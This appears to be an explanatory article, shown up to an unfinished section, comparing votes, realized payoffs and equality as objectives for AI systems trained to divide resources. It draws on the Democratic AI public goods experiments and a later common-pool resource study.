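# Votes, payoffs or equality as the aim of AI systems that divide resources

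## What can an AI that divides resources be told to aim at?

Many institutions divide things among people. Benefit offices divide money, transplant services donated organs, charities aid, and employers work and pay. An allocator is whoever or whatever makes the division, such as an official, a written rule or a computer program. Economists often use the term "social planner" instead, which *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) defines as an individual or institution that "decides who gets what".

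In the 2020s researchers, many of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, began training neural networks to divide resources. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks that run auctions, set taxes in simulated economies and redistribute money among people playing games. It describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its products as not ready for real tax or health policy. Other researchers have surveyed the people affected about how an algorithm should match charitable donations to recipients or rank patients who need a kidney. All of these projects must decide what should count as a good division before they can start.

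### Training on an objective

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a single number. Suppose the allocator divides a common fund among four players of a game. Its neural network takes in what each player had and contributed, and outputs four shares. The players react, the game continues, and the researchers' code computes a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely, and the process repeats.

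That much repetition would be too slow and expensive with real people. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) therefore recorded people playing and trained other networks to imitate them. They trained the allocator on these virtual players before trying it with human players.

An AI that divides resources is trained to raise a score, and nothing in the training loop checks whether that score is a good objective. The allocator gets better at producing whatever the score counts, such as votes or coins. Researchers have chosen quite different scores. The Democratic AI team used votes, while the 2024 study used the money that players took home, added up over all players and rounds. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also uses a sum of everyone's returns, which it calls "social welfare". A sum is only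 one social welfare function, meaning a formula that combines everyone's payoffs into one number and ranks divisions by it. In *The AI Economist* (2021), the planner sets taxes in a simulated economy, and its objective is total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* argues that even a good knowledge of economics could not settle which of these aims to use. Economists can estimate that higher interest rates will lower both inflation and employment, but to recommend a rate they also need a moral view on how much inflation and employment matter. A government cannot avoid the question by leaving things as they are, since keeping the present distribution amounts to preferring it to the available alternatives. With a trained allocator, the choice is hard to overlook because somebody must write down a formula before training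 can begin.

### Three aims applied to three plans

The possible aims fall into three groups: the division people vote for, the division that leaves them with the most, and the division that a principle of fairness requires. A small example shows how much these can differ. Four people face three plans, and each number is a payoff, meaning the total a person ends up with.

| Plan | Payoffs | Total | Lowest payoff | Gini coefficient |
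|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 6, 5, 5 | 36 | 5 | 0.32 |
| B | 3, 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 3 | 0.15 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 28 | 7 | 0 |

**Votes.** An allocator with this aim looks for the division that most people would choose over the alternatives. In the Democratic AI experiments, groups played under two mechanisms (fixed rules that turn what people do into what each receives) and then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. Suppose each of the four people here votes for whichever plan pays them more. Plan B then beats both Plan A and Plan C by three votes to one. An option that wins every such two-way contest is called a Condorcet winner. The size of the gains and losses doesn't affect the result. In a move from A to B, the first person loses 17 and the other three gain only 11 in total, but B still wins. Researchers who use votes must also decide whose votes to collect and how to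 combine them, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out.

**Realized payoffs.** Here the allocator maximizes what people actually take home. Over a game of several rounds, the objective in the 2024 study is

$$\sum_i \sum_t s_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is what player $i$ keeps in round $t$. The word "realized" means that the count comes after everyone has reacted to the allocator, so a generous promise that ruins the next round scores badly. Plan A wins with 36. A coin adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, and a plan of (36, 0, 0, 0) would tie with A.

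A **distributive principle** specifies the pattern that a division should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that strict equality requires everyone to have the same level of material goods and services. Plan C is the only one of the plans that meets this requirement, but a plan that gave everyone a single coin would also meet it.

Neither Plan A nor Plan B is equal, so to compare them the allocator needs a measure of *how* unequal a division is. The most common is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the expected gap between the incomes of two people who meet by chance, divided by twice the average income. In Plan A the average payoff is 9. Matching each of the four people with each of the four, themselves included, gives 16 pairings with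 an average gap of 5.75, and 5.75 divided by 18 is about 0.32. The same steps for Plan B give 2.25 divided by 15, or 0.15. (With only four people, this version of the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75.) Choosing a measure also involves some ethical judgement, because the Gini coefficient responds more to changes around the middle of a distribution than to changes at the very top or bottom, and somebody who worries mainly about the very poor might want a different one.

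The maximin rule picks the division whose worst-off person has the most. It closely resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities in a society's institutions when they work to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. In the example, maximin picks C, where the lowest payoff is 7, and ranks A second and B last. Equality also favors C, but the two aims can easily lead to different choices. If a fourth plan offered (8, 20, 20, 20), maximin would prefer it to C, while strict equality would reject it.

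The remaining principle is that everyone should have enough. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) gives the basic claim as "justice requires that everyone has enough", meaning that benefits below some threshold take priority over benefits above it. Which plans pass depends on the threshold. If "enough" is 5, Plans A and C pass and Plan B fails, because its first person has only 3. If it is 8, no plan passes, so the allocator needs a further rule for choosing among plans that fall short. One possible rule maximizes the number of people who reach the threshold. It selects B, under which three people reach 8, compared with one under A and none under C. Another minimizes the total amount by which people fall below the threshold. It selects C, with a combined shortfall of 4, compared with 5 for B and 8 for A. A programmer told to "make sure everyone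 has enough" would therefore still need a threshold and a rule for cases where no plan gets everyone to it.

Combining the three aims by majority gives no overall favourite in this example. Votes rank the plans B, C, A; total payoff ranks them A, B, C; maximin ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A formula that blends the aims does produce a winner. Multiplying each plan's total payoff by one minus its Gini coefficient, roughly as the AI Economist does, gives 24.5 for A, 25.5 for B and 28 for C. But whoever picks that formula decides how much equality is worth in coins, and a different blend could favour a different plan.

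### When the total depends on how people respond

The table makes the allocator's job look easier than it usually is, because it lists final payoffs as if somebody had already worked out how everyone would behave. When an executor divides a legacy of 30 coins among four heirs, behavior doesn't affect the total. The coins add up to 30 however they are split, so the executor can't use total payoff in money to choose between splits and can only use votes or a principle. In most economic divisions, the amount available grows or shrinks with how people respond. People who expect to keep more may work more, and people who feel cheated may stop contributing.

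Economists study this with the public goods game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form, in which each of N players decides how much to put into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a factor M and divides the result equally among the players, so a player who puts in one coin gets M/N coins back from it. When M is between 1 and N, each contribution raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less.

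The Democratic AI experiments used four players and a factor of 1.6, so each contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to every player. A player's payoff is the endowment (what the player had at the start of the round), minus the contribution, plus the payout from the fund. If all four players have an endowment of ten coins and contribute everything, the fund of 40 becomes 64 and each player ends with 16. If one of them keeps her ten coins, the fund of 30 becomes 48 and each player receives 12, so she ends with 22 and the others with 12. Contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute is called free riding. A player earns more by free riding whatever the others do, but if all four contribute nothing, they finish with the ten coins they started with.

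How much people free ride depends on the setting. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* reports on an experiment in which people played a series of one-off games. Average contributions fell from 6.53 tokens in the first period to 1.64 by the ninth and 1.07 by the twenty-seventh, and the median contribution was zero from the third period onwards. About a fifth of the participants were still giving something at the end. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), by contrast, pairs of equally placed people played together for at least 20 rounds, and contributions held fairly steady at around 70 percent of endowments. Lasting partners can return or withdraw favours, but strangers in a one-off game cannot.

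An allocator can remove the incentive to free ride by paying each player 1.6 times that player's own contribution. In the Democratic AI experiments, contributions rose over time under this proportional rule and fell under equal sharing.

In some of those games the endowments are unequal, with ten coins for one player and two for each of the others. If everybody contributes everything, the proportional rule yields payoffs of (16, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2), and equal sharing yields 6.4 each, which is far better by the standard of equality and by maximin. But equal sharing turns the rich player's ten coins into 6.4, and that player would have 12.4 by contributing nothing. If the rich player does hold back and the other three still contribute everything, payoffs under equal sharing become (12.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4). All four players then have less than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient is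 0.38 in both cases. Real players seldom respond so completely, but the example shows that equal payouts, which are a mechanism, may do nothing to achieve the aim of equal payoffs.

The difficulty grows when the fund carries over from round to round. In the 2024 study, the allocator hands out coins from a common pool that starts at 200 coins. Recipients may keep what they get or return some of it. Returned coins replenish the pool with interest, and the game ends for everyone if the pool is empty. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) sets the problem in a network in which every person is also a local pool. The planner can influence cooperation only through what it allocates.

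An aim is therefore hard to judge in advance, because its results depend on behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Alsobay and colleagues tested a single change of rule across 360 versions of the public goods game, with 7,100 participants. They compared games in which players could pay to punish one another with games in which they could not. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of endowments. But it lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale that runs from no cooperation to full cooperation, because punishing costs both sides money. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings, from a rise of 43 percent to a fall of 44 percent. Both laypeople and specialists predicted such results for new versions of the game less accurately than the researchers' statistical models did.

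The effect of unequal endowments on total payoff depends on the kind of project. Wang and colleagues found that when the return grew in proportion to contributions, groups gained most if the more productive partner also had the larger endowment. When the return arrived only once contributions passed a threshold, unequal endowments reduced the total. An allocator designed only to maximize total payoff would therefore need to know which kind of project it was funding before it could determine whether people should start with equal endowments.

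Virtual players help supply this missing knowledge, but they learn from people who played under a different mechanism. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the method, because designers need a good model of people to find a good mechanism, but need that mechanism in place to gather data for the model. One remedy they describe is to train an allocator, try it on new people, train the next allocator on what those people did, and repeat.

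## What does an allocator learn when it is trained to win votes?

The idea of training an allocator to win votes comes from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022). They chose votes so that AI researchers, who may be biased or unlike the wider population, would not have to decide for everyone what a good division is. They recruited 4,776 participants for the three main experiments through crowdsourcing websites in Britain and the United States.

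### The game and its three hand-made rules

Groups of four people played the public goods game online for money. In every round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Chance decided who got the large endowment. All four privately chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. The fund was multiplied by 1.6, and a "referee" then divided all of it among them.

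Each group first practised for ten rounds in which the fund was returned to the players in equal shares. It then played ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B, and each player voted for the one they wanted for a short final game. Players didn't know who or what the referees were or what rules they followed, so they had to judge by results. The vote worked as a lottery. If three of the four players picked A, the group had a 75 percent chance of playing the final game with A, so every vote changed the odds and nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

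One referee was the trained allocator, and in most games the other followed a rule that the researchers had written by hand. They used three such rules and named them after positions in political philosophy. Equal sharing is their strict egalitarian rule, and the proportional rule is their libertarian one. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the *fraction* of their endowment that people give, on the view that people should answer for their choices but not for where they started. If player $i$ has endowment $e_i$ and contributes $c_i$, and all the contributions add up to $C$, the payouts are

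$$\text{strict egalitarian: } \frac{1.6\,C}{4} \qquad \text{libertarian: } 1.6\,c_i \qquad \text{liberal egalitarian: } 1.6\,C\,\frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

In an example round, four players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 4 and 0. The 13 coins in the fund become 20.8. Each cell of the table gives a player's payout, then their payoff.

| Rule | Richer player (gives 5 of 10) | Two full contributors (give 4 of 4) | Free rider (gives 0 of 4) |
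|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.2 → 10.2 | 5.2 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 9.2 |
| Libertarian | 8 → 13 | 6.4 → 6.4 | 0 → 4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.16 → 9.16 | 8.32 → 8.32 | 0 → 4 |

The free rider ends with 9.2 coins under the strict egalitarian rule, while two people with the same endowment who gave everything end with 5.2 each. She gets nothing from the fund under the other two rules.

The liberal egalitarian rule has a different weakness, which shows in the richer player's column. She puts in five of her ten coins and gets 4.16 back, so she would have done better to keep all ten. If she gave all ten, the fund would be 28.8, and an even split with the two full contributors would leave her with 9.6, still less than the ten she started with. But if she gives nothing, the fund drops from 20.8 to 12.8, and the two contributors get 6.4 each instead of 8.32.

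Real players behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In the first experiment, with 756 people, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule. The richer player's contributions stayed flat, and were lower in groups where the other three had less. An allocator trained to win votes therefore has to appeal to the poorer players, who have three of the four votes, while keeping the richer player contributing. That player may hold more than half of the coins, and will stop sharing them if the terms are bad enough.

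### From recorded games to a trained allocator

Koster and colleagues trained their virtual players on about 4,000 records of pilot games under various mechanisms. Each virtual player uses everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far in the game to estimate the probability of each number of coins that a person in that position might contribute next. The researchers checked these predictions against the games of 384 other people, which were not used in training.

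Virtual players also need a way to vote. In the pilot games, people's votes had depended most on relative payout, meaning the payout divided by the endowment. The researchers therefore added up each virtual player's relative payouts over the ten rounds under each mechanism, $R_A$ and $R_B$, and set the probability of a vote for A to

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

When the two sums are equal, each mechanism has an even chance of getting the vote. Suppose that mechanism A pays a player one coin more in every round. For a player with an endowment of four, this adds 0.25 to the relative payout each round and 2.5 over the game, which makes the probability of a vote for A 97 percent. For a player with an endowment of ten, the difference over the game is 1 and the probability is 80 percent. An allocator trained on these votes can therefore win more support with the same coin by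 giving it to a poorer player, which matters for whether winning votes also serves welfare. The formula leaves out the coins that players keep, so a free rider who receives nothing counts as badly served even if she still has her whole endowment. The number 1.4 sets how sharply votes respond to differences, and a wide range of other values produced similar allocators.

An election also needs an opponent. To find a strong one, the researchers built a family of mechanisms with two adjustable settings:

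$$y_i = (1-v)\,r\,[\,w\,c_i + (1-w)\,\bar{c}_{-i}\,] + v\,r\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\bar{\rho}_{-i}\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the payout, $r$ is 1.6, $\rho_i$ is the fraction of the endowment that player $i$ contributes, $P$ is the sum of those fractions, and a bar marks the average for the other three players. As $v$ goes from 0 to 1, the basis for payouts shifts from the coins contributed to the fractions of endowments contributed. The setting $w$ determines how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution. The libertarian rule has $v=0$ and $w=1$, the liberal egalitarian rule has $v=w=1$, and $w=1/4$ gives equal shares for any $v$.

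The researchers then held a round-robin tournament among members of this family, with virtual players voting. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every other entrant, which made it the Condorcet winner. Its margins over similar rules were small. In the results included with Koster and colleagues' preprint, it took 53.3 percent of simulated votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6 percent against a rule halfway between the two. The researchers used it as the opponent when they trained the allocator.

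For each update of the allocator's network, the computer simulated 512 pairs of ten-round games, with one game in each pair under the allocator and the other under the liberal egalitarian rule, and counted the 2,048 resulting votes. The objective was the average number of votes the allocator won, and training ran for 10,000 updates. A majority earned no extra credit, so winning three votes in every group scored the same as winning four in half of the groups and two in the rest.

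A change to the network affects votes in two ways. First, it changes payouts directly. The voting formula is smooth, so calculus gives the exact effect of a slightly larger share on a player's vote. Second, it changes what players contribute in later rounds. Virtual players draw whole numbers of coins at random, so this effect has no ordinary derivative, and the researchers estimated it with a policy gradient. This method adjusts the payouts to make virtual players more likely to repeat the contributions that occurred in games with many votes. The estimate leaves out first-round contributions, because players make them before seeing how the allocator pays.

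The researchers repeated the whole process with new players before they settled on a final version, which they called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism.

### How people voted

The learned rule won more votes than each of the three hand-made rules. It took 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. People in a group share the same experience, so their votes are not independent, but all three results remained significant in statistical tests that allowed for this.

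Koster and colleagues also chart the votes of richer and poorer players separately for each set of endowments. Summing the counts over the four unequal conditions gives the following vote shares for the learned rule.

| Rival | All votes | Richer players, unequal endowments | Poorer players, unequal endowments | All players, equal endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 44% | 72% | 71% |
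| Libertarian | 61% | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% | 56% | 50% | 65% |

(The counts in the chart for the libertarian rule come to 716 votes, not 740, which would raise its overall figure to 63 percent.)

When players chose between the learned rule and the libertarian rule, their votes split by wealth. In groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, poorer players cast 92 of their 108 votes for the learned rule, while richer players cast only 4 of their 36 for it.

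The learned rule's victory over the liberal egalitarian rule is less impressive than the total vote suggests. When everyone has the same endowment, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because contributing the same amount means contributing the same fraction. The learned rule clearly beat this shared rule in both sets of equal-endowment games, with 62 and 65 percent of the vote. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, write that the allocator overcompensated people who gave a lot, presumably so that players found out sooner that contributing paid. When endowments differed, the learned rule took only 711 of 1,372 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 52 percent. Its lead was reliable when the poorer players had six or eight coins. When they had two or four, its share was slightly below half, and Koster and colleagues found no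 reliable difference. So in the most unequal games, where redistribution matters most, a one-line formula was about as popular as the trained network.

### What the network had learned

A neural network's rule can be too complicated to describe, so the researchers gave the allocator no memory. The shares it gives out depend only on the current round, which let them plot the shares on a chart with the richer player's contribution on one axis and the poorer players' average contribution on the other.

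The chart shows a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, in which a player's share depends on the fraction of her endowment that she contributes. It differs mainly in that players who gave less than about half of their endowment got back almost nothing. The richer player in the round worked out above gave exactly half, which is close to that threshold. Compared with the hand-made rules, the learned rule was a good compromise between the group's total payoff and equality, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

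The penalty has to be relative because the allocator hands out the whole fund, so whatever it withholds from one player goes to the others. The allocator also treats players in identical positions identically. If four people with equal endowments each put in one coin, each gets a quarter of the fund, or 1.6 coins, even if they could all have given much more. The rule punishes people for giving less than the rest of their group, which gives them a reason to try to give more than the others.

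The preprint by Koster and colleagues includes a statistical analysis of what predicted votes, which bears on whether people chose this rule because they thought it was fair or because it paid them more. Only a player's relative payout predicted votes reliably against every rival rule. A player's absolute payout also mattered in the contests with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, while the group's total contributions made no reliable difference. Adding the Gini coefficient or the payouts of other players made the predictions worse. But in the same two contests, the learned rule had an advantage that none of these measures accounted for.

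After voting, participants answered seven questions about which referee was fairer, more lenient, better for everyone and so on. Every answer except the one about leniency was related to the vote. The strongest predictor by far was the answer about which referee would leave the participant better off, and the researchers conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The answers about fairness are hard to interpret because people gave them just after voting and may have been justifying their choice. On this evidence, an allocator trained on votes in this game learns mainly what pays most people well given their endowment, and to a lesser extent what they consider just.

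### "Rational" players and human referees

The researchers also trained an allocator on simulated "rational" players who pursued their own payoff. If voters mostly want money, this might avoid the need to record thousands of people playing. The simulated players started with a random level of generosity. After each round, they changed their contribution in whichever direction would have raised their own payoff, assuming nobody else changed theirs. They voted by the same formula as the other virtual players.

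With unequal endowments, the allocator trained on these players learned to neglect the richer player and pay out mainly to the other three. This should please three voters and displease only one, but with real people the richer player soon stopped contributing and the group's total payoff fell. Of 736 participants who played under both this allocator and one trained on imitations of people, 57 percent preferred the latter. When endowments were equal, the two did about equally well.

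The failure looks less complete among the poorer players. In the two most unequal conditions, they split almost evenly, casting 106 of their 219 votes for the allocator trained on human data. That allocator came out ahead in those conditions because 50 of the 73 richer players voted for it. The "rational" players were also quite short-sighted, since they responded to the last round and did no planning. The experiment therefore compares human data with one simple model of self-interest, and a better model might have done better.

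The last experiment replaced the rival allocator with people. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour. The referees took a quiz, practised on virtual players and learned after each practice game how many votes they had won. They then divided the fund for real groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 for every vote. To stop players from simply choosing the faster referee, the researchers delayed the allocator's decisions by amounts taken from human reaction times.

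The allocator won 62 percent of the votes against human referees. The referees were more reluctant to give the richer player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who gave most of what they had. They did have the advantage of remembering what each player had done in earlier rounds, which the allocator could not do. But the comparison is uneven, because the allocator had practised on about five million simulated games under its own rule, while a referee had practised on three full games and a short refresher. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair divisions, which is true, though little of that experience involves maximizing votes in an investment game.

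### What if the majority is rich?

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour the many at the expense of the few, a problem known as the "tyranny of the majority". They say the problem is less acute in their game because they modelled its endowments on real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. In a summary for DeepMind's website, they say more bluntly that they made sure the minority consisted of the better-endowed players.

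So the poor did well partly because there were three of them. If three players instead had ten coins, one had two, and everybody contributed everything, the libertarian rule would give payoffs of 16, 16, 16 and 3.2, and the liberal egalitarian rule would give everyone 12.8. The three richer players would get more under the libertarian rule, so they would probably vote for it. The poorer player would get four times as much under the liberal egalitarian rule, but she has only one vote. An allocator trained in such groups would have a reason to learn to redistribute less. None of the main experiments included a group like this.

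As one remedy, Koster and colleagues suggest changing the objective, for example by adding a term for fairness or a constraint that protects particular groups, much as laws protect minorities. That could work, but somebody would have to choose the term and its weight, and the vote was appealing because researchers didn't have to make this kind of decision.

### How far the result carries

The game was small in several ways. Participants earned at most £8, including a fixed fee, for 20 to 30 minutes of play. They played ten rounds under each mechanism. The fund started afresh every round, unlike the common pool in the same group's later work on payoffs, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Players received large endowments by luck, and everyone could see that the endowments were fixed for the whole game. That suits a rule that compensates people for a poor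 start. Players who believed they had earned their ten coins might have resisted more, but the experiments didn't test this.

The form of the vote matters too, because each participant compared only two mechanisms, after trying both. A mechanism that wins several of these votes isn't necessarily the one people would choose from all possible mechanisms, and the researchers had picked its rivals. They describe this as a way of keeping humans in control, since the result of an election depends on who is allowed to stand. It also means that their own judgement still influenced the result. Because participants voted from experience, it's unclear how they would have voted if somebody had explained the rules to them beforehand. The researchers raise this question themselves and note that some people might prefer a human referee simply for being human.

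*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, comes closest to a replication. It removed the hand-picked opponent from training. It followed the repeated cycle of training and trial that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, starting with a random mechanism under which groups played twice. The two games went differently even though the mechanism was the same, and people's votes between them showed what they liked. In each cycle, the allocator in training competed against copies of itself for the votes of virtual players. A model fitted to everything that had happened in a game generated those votes, without assuming that they depended on relative payouts.

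After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the allocator had learned much the same policy as before, including the near-zero payouts for low contributors. This is good evidence that the earlier policy was not just a product of the chosen opponent or the voting formula. The evidence that the policy is popular is weaker. In a final test with new people, it won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as in the original study, but this time the result fell just short of statistical significance. Both studies used the same game, so they don't show what an allocator trained on votes would learn in a different one.

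Neither study shows what would happen if people tried to exploit the allocator. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a participant could probably learn to disrupt this kind of mechanism. People who knew that their games would serve as training data might also play to push the final rule in their favour. Players in the experiments had little reason to do either, since they could gain only a few pounds and didn't know how the referees worked. A benefit claimant who faced the same allocator every month would have much more reason to try.

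Other critics object to calling the method democratic. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe it as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organized groups and public argument. In the deliberative theories associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people may change their minds as they hear one another's reasons, but an algorithm that adds up existing preferences gives them no chance to do so. They fear that calling such systems democratic could help justify a more technocratic government in which citizens are less involved.

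This objection doesn't affect the experimental results, but it does limit what a win in the game can justify. Koster and colleagues had already said that they were proposing a research method, not "AI government", and they want elected people to decide whether to adopt anything it produces. Tacchetti and colleagues later conceded that training on votes implements only a limited version of democracy.

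The word "democratic" may also suggest that people will be better off because they had a say. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that anyone who defends democratic methods on this ground must show that the benefit occurs and that expert decisions could not achieve it instead. The Democratic AI experiments give some evidence of the benefit, since most participants voted for the learned rule and mostly voted according to what they had gained. They are a poor test of whether experts could do as well, because the human referees were briefly trained amateurs who were also trying to win votes. A fairer comparison would need an expert, or an allocator, that tried to raise people's payoffs without asking them to vote.

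## What does an allocator learn when it is trained to raise payoffs?

The most direct way to compare votes with payoffs is to keep the public goods game and change only the allocator's score. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, did roughly this. Their allocator divides the same kind of fund, but its score is the players' average payoff. If the endowments add up to $E$ and the contributions to $C$, the total payoff is

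$$(E - C) + 1.6\,C = E + 0.6\,C$$

This formula does not depend on who receives the fund. The allocator scores well by getting players to contribute coins, and payouts matter only because they affect what people contribute next. If a rich player contributes ten coins, all ten count toward the score, though she would have only one of the four votes in an election.

Balaguer and colleagues trained this allocator on simulated players, without any data from people. The players began with random contributions and took ten small steps towards whatever raised their own payoff. The computer then adjusted the allocator to raise average payoffs over all ten steps, and repeated this 5,000 times with new players. Even the proportional rule would eventually lead such players to contribute everything, so a trained allocator can improve on it mainly by getting them to do so sooner. In a test with 236 groups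 of people, average payoffs were higher under the trained allocator than under equal, random or proportional payouts. This evidence is fairly weak because the paper doesn't report how evenly the gains were spread, and the researchers had to discard 39 percent of the responses because they were random moves standing in for players who had left.

### A pool that can run dry

In the public goods game, everyone receives a fresh endowment each round, however badly the last one went. The common-pool study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, takes this safety net away. Players have no coins of their own and depend on what the allocator hands out from the common pool. Coins that they return instead of keeping grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never hold more than the 200 coins it starts with, and it cannot recover from zero. If $y_i$ is the payout to player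 $i$ and $c_i$ is what that player returns, the pool $R$ changes as follows:

$$R_{t+1} = \min\Big(200,\; R_t - \sum_i y_{i,t} + 1.4 \sum_i c_{i,t}\Big)$$

(The published paper writes the growth factor as 0.4 and the preprint as 1.4, but the game is the same.)

The allocator's score is the surplus, the total number of coins that all four players keep over 40 rounds. Suppose it hands out a full pool of 200 coins. If the players return 142.9, these grow to 200 and refill the pool, so the group can keep 57.1 coins, or about 29 percent, in every round. If the allocator divides the pool equally, each player gets 50, returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3. But it could also give all 200 to one player, who returns 142.9 and keeps 57.1 while the other three get nothing. The surplus over 40 rounds is 2,286 in both cases, although the Gini coefficient is 0 under equal division and 0.75, the maximum for four players,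 when one player gets everything.

The same holds for any objective that is a plain sum. For example, the planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* tries to infer the hidden traits of simulated agents. If it inferred that some of them would use resources more productively than others, favouring them would raise the sum. So if an allocator trained on payoffs does treat people equally, it must be because of how people behave.

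### Equal, proportional and mixed rules

The researchers first tried three simple rules. All of them start with equal payouts and then hand out the whole pool in every round according to

$$y_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With $w=1$ everyone gets the same amount, with $w=0$ payouts are proportional to what people returned in the last round, and $w=0.5$ mixes the two equally.

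Suppose the pool is full, each player gets 50 coins, three players return 35.7 each and the fourth keeps everything. The returned coins grow to 150. The equal rule pays everyone 37.5, including the free rider, who is 35.7 coins ahead of the others. The proportional rule pays 50 to each of the three and nothing to the free rider, who then has nothing to return and so gets nothing in any later round.

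Milder stinginess can have much the same result under the proportional rule. If three players always return 80 percent of their payouts and the fourth returns 60 percent, the pool stays full, but after ten rounds the fourth player's payout has fallen from 50 coins to less than four. Each smaller payout limits what she can return, which reduces her next payout. Because players can return only whole coins, anyone who receives less than one coin can't return anything.

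In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of the three rules and 40 under the trained allocator.

| Mechanism | Surplus | Gini coefficient | Someone still in at round 40 | All four still in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | highest of the simple rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
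| Trained allocator | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The equal and mixed rules have low Gini coefficients largely because most of their games collapsed and left everybody with little. The proportional rule kept more games going, but never with all four players.

The last cell of the table is uncertain because the paper's wording is unclear. The paper reports that 65 percent of the trained allocator's games survived and that all four players remained in 55 percent "of these", which would be about 36 percent of all games. But 55 percent of the 26 surviving games would be 14.3 games, while 55 percent of all 40 games is 22, so the figure may refer to all games. If the 36 percent figure is right, the trained allocator kept all four players in only slightly more often than the mixed rule did. Its advantage in surplus is the same either way.

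### What the trained allocator did

The researchers trained their virtual players on 537 recorded games and then trained the allocator on the virtual players. Both the players and the allocator had a memory of the game so far, which the vote-trained allocator lacked. A version of the new allocator without memory did only slightly worse.

The trained allocator's payouts depended heavily on the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it paid mostly the people who had been returning coins, and when the pool was high, it paid everyone more equally. To check that pool size was the cause, Koster and colleagues gave the allocator false readings of the pool in simulated games. When the reading was 90 percent too low, the allocator behaved much like the proportional rule, and when the reading was too high, payouts became more equal.

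The trained allocator also excluded players often but briefly. It typically paid a player nothing for one to five rounds, then made a payout generous enough for that player to start contributing again. Its payouts were most closely linked to what players returned in the same round, whereas payouts under the proportional rule depend on what players returned in the previous round. The researchers take this to mean that the allocator was coaxing people with generous payouts more than it was responding to their past behaviour.

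This policy produced a fairly equal division although its objective had no term for equality. In the games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with a higher surplus tended to have a lower Gini coefficient (a correlation of −0.5), whereas under the proportional rule they tended to have a higher one. The cap on the pool is a partial explanation. In simulations, the last remaining player tended to return more than the pool could hold. If she gets 200 coins and returns 160, they grow to 224, but 24 of these are lost, and she has kept only 40 coins when she could have kept 57.1 and still filled the pool. With four players in the game, the share returned under the trained allocator was close to the ideal of 71 percent most of the time. Excluding people therefore wasted coins, so bringing them back helped the allocator maximize the total.

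When Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the objective in later simulations, a heavier penalty lowered both the Gini coefficient and the surplus. A better allocator could increase equality without reducing the surplus up to a point, but beyond that somebody would have to decide how much surplus to give up for more equality.

### A one-line substitute

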